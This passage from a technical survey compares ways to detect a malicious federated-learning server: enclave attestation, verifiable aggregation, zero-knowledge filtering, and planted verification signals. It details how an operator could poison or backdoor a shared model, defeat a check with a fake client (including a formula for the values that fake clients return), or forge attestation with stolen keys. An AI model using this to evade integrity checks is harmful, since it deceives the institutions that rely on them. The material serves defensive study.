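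The operator could also upload poisoned examples from fake phones. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service does not prevent this. The privacy protections limit the influence of each upload, but not the number of fake uploads. The program gives the finished model to the operator unencrypted, and the operator could alter it before sending it to users.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem. The paper argues that ordinary attestation reveals little about the final model because it describes the program before training begins. In ExclaveFL, clients and server run every step in a protected area, which then issues a signed record containing hashes of the inputs, code and outputs.

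An auditor links these records into a graph of the whole training run. If the aggregation step produced a model with the hash 77c2 but a hospital's next training step started from one with the hash 90ae, somebody changed the model in between. If the server left out a hospital's update, the graph has a missing connection. The auditor can also check the released model by comparing its hash with the last record.

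Guo and colleagues built the system on NVFlare, the framework the banks used in Roth and colleagues' fraud experiment. With four clients, it slowed training by less than 12%. Auditing simulated records for 100 clients over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage. Hospitals and banks could handle this overhead, but every client needs suitable hardware, so the system isn't practical for phones.

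The table compares the three designs at the six points where an operator can tamper, assuming that the hardware works as intended.

| Point of tampering | Takagi and Hasegawa | Google's Gboard system | ExclaveFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Not protected | Operator can supply it | Hash recorded, but a backdoor could go unnoticed |
| Choice of clients | Limits how often each client takes part | Program chooses from the uploads it receives | Auditor can see who was left out |
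| Fake clients | Relies on a trusted client list | Not prevented | Poisoned training data can pass |
| Aggregation | Sum protected, model update not | Protected | Tampering detectable |
| Different models for different clients | One model recorded per round | Phones don't need the model for training | Tampering detectable |
| Final model | Not protected | Operator can alter it after release from the protected area | Replacement detectable |

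### When the hardware fails

#### Side channels

A program in a protected area can leak information through side effects such as its timing, the size of its messages and the order in which it accesses memory. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding such leaks. They describe how Google has added a layer of encryption to one of its analytics systems so that individual data never appear in readable form on the server, even inside the protected area.

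This extra layer protects the clients' data, but clients still depend on attestation to know which program ran. For poisoning, it usually doesn't matter if an administrator can read the global model, because clients receive it anyway in ordinary federated learning. The serious risk is a leaked signing key, which the administrator could use to forge evidence that the approved program ran.

ExclaveFL's design reduces this risk by keeping its only secret, the signing key, in a separate security processor. An administrator who read everything else in the protected area still could not forge a record. However, the design requires changes to AMD's firmware that the researchers could not make, so their prototype signs records in software on the main processor, which is somewhat easier to attack.

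#### Physical attacks on memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that tap the connection between the processor and its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) lists Battering RAM and Wiretap, which work on older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5. For TEE.fail, the attacker must have compromised the operating system's kernel and must place a small device between a memory module and its slot, which takes about three minutes.

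The Hacker News (2025) reported that a device costing less than $1,000 can extract cryptographic keys from machines that use Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Researchers used stolen attestation keys to run work on a graphics processor outside the protected area while still passing attestation. A malicious administrator could use the same approach to run a server that poisons the model while clients received false proof that the approved server was running.

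A rogue administrator is unusually well placed to do this. Root access gives them control of the operating system, and if the hospital runs its own server, they may also have a key to the server room.

AMD does not plan a fix because, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Eichner and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, partly because they require a high degree of sophistication. That argument is harder to accept now that somebody has built the equipment for under $1,000. Schneier on Security objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against this kind of attacker.

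A better solution is to keep the administrator away from the machine. Takagi and Hasegawa suggest using a cloud provider, whose customers can't open its servers. If a consortium rented its server, a rogue administrator would need an accomplice at the data centre. This doesn't help if the suspected operator is a company that owns the data centre.

#### The chip maker

Clients also have to trust the processor's manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the keys derived from them. If those secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, a signature no longer proves that a genuine chip produced the report. Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer and the server operator are independent and don't collude.

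Eichner and colleagues argue that their guarantees hold as long as either the hardware works or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. If the operator is malicious, the rest of the platform is already compromised, so the guarantees depend entirely on the hardware. Relying on the hardware is still a big improvement for three hospitals worried about one of their own administrators, who is very unlikely to have AMD's certification keys. Clients that don't want to rely on a chip maker would need a cryptographic proof that the aggregation was computed correctly.

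## Checking that the server combined the updates correctly

Clients can also check the server's result without knowing which program produced it or trusting a chip maker. In verifiable aggregation, the server has to show that the average it sends out follows from the updates it received. If an administrator overwrites the model between rounds, the altered model fails this check even though the server's code is clean. Clients don't want to show each other their updates, so they need a way to check the average without seeing the individual updates.

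### Commitments

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. A client publishes a value that fixes its update without revealing it, and it can't later claim that the envelope contained something else. Lesaignoux and colleagues use Pedersen commitments, which have the form

C = m × G + r × H

Here m is the secret number, r is a random number, and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together, and nobody can feasibly find two different pairs of m and r that give the same C. The random number is necessary because a model weight has few possible values. If weights run from −1 to 1 and are rounded to four decimal places, there are only 20,001 possibilities, and without r anyone could find m by trying them all.

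Adding commitments together gives a commitment to the sum of their values. In the hospital example, the updates multiplied by data size were +10, −30 and +120. Suppose the hospitals choose the random numbers 5, 8 and 2 (real ones would be enormous). The three commitments then add up to 100 × G + 15 × H. The server announces a total of 100 and a combined random number of 15, and anyone can check that these match the sum of the commitments.

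To send out 0.90 instead of 0.60, the administrator would have to announce a total of 400. The administrator would then need another random number that produces the same point, and finding one is infeasible. The first hospital can therefore prove that 0.90 is false without seeing the others' updates, though it still has to trust the scan counts the others report.

VerifyNet (2019) was one of the first systems to apply this idea to federated learning. It used a homomorphic hash, which lets anyone calculate the hash of a sum from the hashes of its parts. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* explains that VerifyNet was slow because it needed a bilinear pairing, a computationally heavy cryptographic operation, for every entry in the update. VeriFL (2020) reduced the amount of data by having each client commit to a short hash of its update instead of the full update.

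Some later schemes are still slow. Qin and colleagues timed LightVeriFL on three image classifiers. The scheme, which checks several rounds in one batch, added about 39 seconds per round for the smallest classifier and 1,934 seconds, or 32 minutes, for the largest.

### Signatures that add up

Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, describe a much faster check that needs only one server and works with secure aggregation:

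1. Before training, each client creates a signing key and publishes the matching verification key on a public bulletin board.
2. In each round, the client masks its update for secure aggregation and signs the unmasked version.
3. The server adds up the masked updates, which gives the true total, and combines the signatures into one.
4. Each client checks the combined signature against the total and the participants' verification keys. It then divides by the number of participants and updates its own copy of the model.

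If the server adds anything to the total, the combined signature no longer matches. It can't repair the signature without a client's secret key.

For a model with a million parameters, signing took a client 2.8 seconds and checking took about 10 milliseconds. The server needed 15 milliseconds to combine signatures from 1,000 clients. The scheme works on whole numbers, so clients have to round their weights first. Rounding to four decimal places didn't affect accuracy, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on CIFAR from 79% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. The scheme also needs a trusted party to generate the initial cryptographic settings.

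With a signature to check, a hospital no longer needs white-box testing of the server's averaging code, but it does need to test the program that checks the signature. That program is much smaller and runs on the hospital's own computer, so the hospital knows it is running the code it tested. Phone owners benefit less, because the company that runs the server usually also writes the app that checks the signature.

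The signature proves that the total is correct for a particular list of participants. An administrator who wanted to exclude the third hospital could claim that it had dropped out and produce a valid signature for the other two. The third hospital would notice if it saw the list, but it would have to convince the others that it had sent its update on time. The clients therefore need a record of who submitted what, and the server must not control it.

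### Proving that a filter was applied correctly

Adding up commitments or signatures is enough to check a plain average. If the server also filters out suspicious updates, the clients need to know that it followed the filtering rule. The server can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that secret numbers satisfy a stated condition without revealing anything else about them. For example, the server could prove that a hidden number is at least 0.9 without disclosing it. In the non-interactive version, the prover publishes one message that anyone can check.

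Lesaignoux and colleagues built a protocol that proves both the filtering and the averaging:

1. Each client rescales its update to a length of 1. It publishes a commitment to every parameter and another to the original length, all on a bulletin board that nobody can edit afterwards.
2. The client sends the server the update itself, along with the random numbers that open the commitments.
3. The server adds up the rescaled updates to get a reference direction. It then calculates each update's cosine similarity to this reference, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.
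4. The server excludes every update whose similarity is below a public threshold. It restores the others to their original length and averages them.
5. The server publishes proofs that the similarities, the exclusions and the average are all correct.

Anyone checking the proofs starts from all the commitments on the board at the deadline. If the server left out the third hospital's update, its proof would cover the wrong set of updates and fail.

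Zero-knowledge proofs handle addition, multiplication and simple comparisons well, but division, square roots and sorting are expensive. The researchers therefore avoided rules such as the median and rewrote the similarity test. If u is a rescaled update, R is the reference and T is the threshold, the condition (u·R) / |R| ≥ T becomes

(u·R)² ≥ T² × |R|² and u·R ≥ 0

Suppose R has length 2, u·R is 1.9 and the threshold is 0.9. The similarity is 0.95, so the update should pass. It also passes the rewritten test, because 3.61 is greater than 3.24.

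The server also hides which updates it excluded. It commits to a 1 for each accepted client and a 0 for each rejected one, then proves that it multiplied every update by the right number. This gives attackers less feedback that they could use to craft updates that barely pass the threshold. But an honest hospital with unusual patients could be excluded in every round without finding out. The administrator still couldn't exclude the hospital at will, because the server must prove that it applied the published rule.

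#### Accuracy and cost

The researchers tested the filter on three datasets, with six attacks and between 10% and 40% of the clients malicious. On average, accuracy was 2.67 percentage points lower than in training without an attack. The drop was 1.82 points with their earlier filter, which is impractical to prove, so making the rule provable lowered accuracy by less than one additional point. The drop was 2.82 points with the median and 4.14 with Krum.

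All six attacks were meant to lower the model's general accuracy. None was a backdoor, so these results don't show whether the filter would stop a client that plants hidden behaviour.

The researchers' prototype produced and checked its proofs, which took up hundreds of megabytes, within minutes. For larger models, the researchers estimated the time per round from the number of cryptographic operations.

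| Parameters | Clients | Producing the proofs | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

The 147-second estimate looks low, because the work should grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Even so, a few minutes per round would be acceptable for a consortium of hospitals or banks with a small model, but not for a phone-based system. At 1,803 seconds per round, the proofs alone would take about 63 days over 3,000 rounds, and the Japanese Gboard model had 6,500 phones per round instead of 1,000.

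#### What the guarantee assumes

The security theorem requires an unforgeable signature on every submission, only one submission per client per round, and a bulletin board that nobody can rewrite, with a clear deadline. Unless the clients also prove that they scaled their updates correctly, the theorem also requires that the server not help a client get a wrongly scaled update accepted. Checking those extra proofs would take an estimated 28 minutes per round for a million parameters and 1,000 clients.

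The biggest drawback is that the server sees every update in readable form. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left privacy from the server for later work. Hospitals that adopted the protocol because they distrusted the administrator would be showing that administrator the updates that secure aggregation hides. The protocol protects the model, but it is a poor choice if the administrator might want to steal patient records.

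### Using two servers

*PRoVeFL* keeps the updates private by dividing the work between at least two servers. With two, it works like this:

1. The servers create a shared encryption key, so neither can decrypt anything alone. They also create a random multiplier that neither of them knows.
2. Each client multiplies its update by the hidden number while encrypting it, and sends half of the parameters to each server. It also publishes a commitment to every parameter.
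3. The servers calculate what the filter needs, such as the distances between updates, on the encrypted values. They then decrypt the results together.
4. Each server checks the other's results against the clients' commitments. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops.

The multiplier hides the real distances but keeps them in order. If it turns distances of 4, 9 and 25 into 28, 63 and 175, the servers can still see which is smallest. They can therefore sort ordinary numbers, which takes much less computation than sorting encrypted ones. This lets *PRoVeFL* support filters that the single-server protocol avoids, including Krum and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each weight.

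With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, applying a simple limit on the size of each weight change took a client 0.73 seconds and each server about 3.5 seconds. More complex filters need more resources. Krum compares every pair of updates, and it needed about 26 GB of communication with 200 clients and only 100,000 parameters.

*PRoVeFL* tests its method against backdoors as well as general sabotage, and accuracy barely fell even with 40% of the clients malicious. But it reports only accuracy, which a good backdoor leaves almost unchanged, so it isn't clear whether the backdoors worked.

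The published commitments are also a concern because they have the form g^u, where u is the secret parameter, without the random part of a Pedersen commitment. The paper argues that recovering u is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, but that problem is hard only when u has too many possible values to try. Bottoni and colleagues point out that another system, RoFL, deliberately recovers 32-bit totals in this way. If *PRoVeFL* encodes its parameters with similar precision, anyone who reads the commitments might work out the clients' updates.

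Clients also have to rely on the honest server to check the result, whereas anyone can check the proofs in Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol. If the servers' operators secretly cooperated, the clients would lose both their privacy and the check.

#### A cheaper check that one fake client can break

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses two servers. One combines the clients' updates, and the other combines short tags that the clients use to check the result. For a model with 20,000 parameters, a client needed about 18 milliseconds to prepare its contribution and 9.5 milliseconds to check the result.

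All the clients share a secret list of multipliers, one for each parameter. To compute its tag, a client multiplies each parameter in its update by the matching multiplier and adds the results. Suppose there are two parameters and the multipliers are 3 and 5. A client with the update (2, 1) has the tag 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11, and one with (4, 3) has the tag 27. The tags add up to 38. The updates add up to (6, 4), and 3 × 6 + 5 × 4 is also 38, so the clients accept that total. If the server changes the total to (6, 5), the result is 43 and the clients reject it.

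Zhou acknowledges that verification becomes infeasible if a server colludes with a client, and excludes this case. In the example, a server that learns the multipliers from one fake client can change the total to (11, 1), because 3 × 11 + 5 × 1 is also 38. Such a server can alter the model almost however it likes and still pass the check. The scheme is suitable for known institutions that don't cooperate with either server, but not for a system where the operator can invent a participant.

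### Planting a signal in the model

Qin and colleagues avoid cryptographic proofs by having clients plant their own harmless backdoors. These show whether the server included a client's update at all, whereas El Mestari and colleagues' marker showed whether the server had diluted it.

1. Each client secretly chooses a small coloured patch, a position for it and a label, such as "bird". It adds the patch to a tenth of its training images.
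2. The clients also receive secret turns. With ten clients, each one is the verifier once every ten rounds, and the server doesn't know whose turn it is.
3. The verifier trains normally, then trains on the marked images and amplifies this extra change so that it survives averaging.
4. When the new global model arrives, the verifier tests it on the marked images. If at least 70% come out as "bird", it accepts the round. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

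In tests on three image datasets, the signal stayed above the 70% threshold when the server was honest and fell to about 10% when the server left out the verifier's update. Later training erased each signal, so old signals didn't interfere with new ones. The check took about one second per round, compared with 32 minutes for LightVeriFL on the same model, and it added no communication.

#### The chance of catching an omission

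Suppose the server leaves out a fraction ρ of the clients in each round, and the verifier always notices if it is one of them. The chance of detection in one round is ρ, so the server gets away with it with probability 1 − ρ. If each round is independent, it gets away with it for k rounds with probability (1 − ρ)^k. The chance that at least one verifier catches it is therefore

1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Qin and colleagues give the same formula. With ρ = 0.1 and k = 100, the chance of escaping detection is 0.9^100, or about 0.0027%, so the chance of detection is about 99.997%, which is consistent with the paper's figure of more than 99.99%.

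The chance of detection is much lower for a short attack, at 10% for one round and 65% for ten. An administrator who needed to exclude a hospital only once would probably go undetected. Imperfect checks matter less over a long run. If a verifier notices only 90% of omissions, ρ in the formula becomes 0.09, and the chance of detection over 100 rounds is still about 99.99%.

The rounds are not independent, because every client gets exactly one turn per cycle. With ten clients, a server that left out the same one for ten rounds would certainly be caught. If it left out a different client each time, the chance of catching it would be about 63%, slightly less than the formula gives.

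The repeating schedule may also be a weakness. In the paper, the verifier announces whether it accepts each result. If the server can tell who made the announcement, it will know the whole schedule after one cycle. It could then leave out a client's update only when it isn't that client's turn to verify. To prevent this, the verifiers would need to announce their decisions anonymously, or the clients would have to draw new turns each cycle.

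### Would the checks catch an added backdoor?

Qin and colleagues' method would probably miss an administrator who includes every update and then adds a backdoor to the average. The verifier's update would still be in the model, so its signal should still be there, and the backdoor would trigger an alarm only if it happened to disrupt that signal. Qin and colleagues tested the method only on omitted updates.

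The cryptographic methods would catch an administrator who altered the average, because the published model would no longer match the clients' updates. Suppose three clients count equally and return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for one weight. The average is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. If the administrator publishes 0.45, the check fails because the updates would have to total 1.35, but the committed values add up to 1.2.

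Now suppose the administrator registers a fake fourth client that returns 0.6. The total is 1.8, so the average is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. The administrator has moved the weight to the same value as before, but now the proof passes because 0.45 is the average of the four submissions. The fake client's value isn't suspicious either, since an honest client also returned 0.6.

The same calculation works for every weight in the model. If n honest clients have an average of A and the administrator wants the result to be X, each of f fake clients should return

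X + (n/f) × (X − A)

With X = 0.45, A = 0.4, n = 3 and f = 1, this gives 0.6. A larger change is harder to hide with one fake client. To reach X = 0.9, that client would have to return 2.4, which a filter might well reject. Thirty fake clients could each return 0.95, and the three honest clients would look like the outliers.

To hit the target exactly, the administrator has to know the honest average before choosing the fake values. This is easy in Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol, because the server receives the updates in readable form and could submit the fake commitment just before the deadline. The clients could prevent this by agreeing that everyone must post commitments before anyone sends an update. But the administrator could still estimate the honest average from earlier rounds, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' malicious client did.

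The filter in that protocol might not help much either, because it compares only the direction of the updates, and the server restores their original length afterwards. At the 0.903 threshold the researchers used to time their prototype, an accepted update could have a sideways component equal to 43% of its length. A very long update could therefore pass the test and still push the average far off course, unless the rule also limited its length.

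| Method | Backdoor added after averaging | Update left out | Fake client with valid credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottoni and colleagues | Caught | Caught if the clients know who took part | Passes |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Caught | Caught | Passes unless the filter excludes it |
| *PRoVeFL* | Caught if one server is honest | Caught if one server is honest | Passes unless the filter excludes it |
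| Zhou | Caught if nobody colludes | Caught if nobody colludes | Can defeat the whole check |
| Qin and colleagues | Probably missed | Likely to be caught over many rounds | Passes |

### Deciding who counts as a client

The usual defense against fake clients is authenticated membership, which means accepting updates only from participants with confirmed identities. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this in a simulated medical federation where the fake clients trained on real records with the labels reversed. The researchers measured performance by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

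Without an identity check, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all kept the AUC at about 0.88 against five fake clients. With ten, the fakes outnumbered the honest clients, and the AUC under these rules fell to between 0.11 and 0.25. Only FoolsGold, a filter that looks for updates that are too similar, still worked, but fake clients can evade it by making their updates differ. With the identity check, the system rejected every fake submission and the AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack.

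The fakes in this test had no valid credentials, so the result shows that the gate works against outsiders. The gate doesn't help if the server's administrator can issue credentials. Genuine members can also do a lot of damage. When the two largest clients reversed their own labels, the final AUC was between 0.204 and 0.810.

The security of this check therefore depends mainly on who controls registration. Bottoni and colleagues assume an infrastructure for registering identities, but a public list of keys doesn't show that each key belongs to a real hospital. A consortium can solve this by having existing members sign each new member's key. The administrator could then add a fake hospital only by deceiving the real ones.

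Membership checks can also reveal which clients took part in each round. To avoid this, Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which show that a message came from a member without showing which one. One version exposes a member that signs twice in the same round. *VeilFL* (2026) is also designed for anonymous but accountable clients. When a client enrols, it proves that it knows a secret number and publishes a tag computed from it. The same secret and public settings always produce the same tag, so reusing the secret would be visible. But somebody still has to issue the membership keys. If the operator did so, they could create any number of fake members, and anonymity would make these harder to find.

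Even with a reliable membership list, the server could choose participants unfairly. Takagi and Hasegawa warn that it could pick only corrupted clients, which would also corrupt the auditors meant to watch it. Jiang and colleagues' random selection method would limit this. It can also work for systems that prefer fast or useful clients, by narrowing the pool first and then drawing from it at random.

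### The starting and released models

A proof that the server averaged the clients' updates correctly doesn't show that the round began with the previous round's result, which the clients also need to know. Institutions can ensure this by keeping the last model they verified and adding the new average themselves, as they do in Bottoni and colleagues' protocol. If an administrator then edited the model file on the server, the clients would be unaffected because none of them would use it. A phone that missed the previous round has no verified copy of the latest model, so it would need a trustworthy public record of that model's hash.

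Clients can't check the first model against an earlier round, and if it contains a backdoor, every later proof can still be valid. Zhou proposes that each of the two servers send the clients a random seed, so that the clients can combine the seeds and generate the starting weights themselves. As long as the servers don't cooperate, neither can plant a backdoor in those weights.

This works only if training starts from random weights. For a pre-trained model, Zhou suggests downloading the weights from a trusted public source such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the clients download the file themselves, or compare its hash with the published one, the server can't tamper with it. But whoever uploaded the model could have put a backdoor in it.

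After training, institutions can use the last model they verified and ignore whatever the server releases. To protect people who receive only the finished model, the clients could post the hash of the final verified version on the public board, so anyone could check the released file against it. A company that compresses the model before release would also have to prove that it did so correctly.
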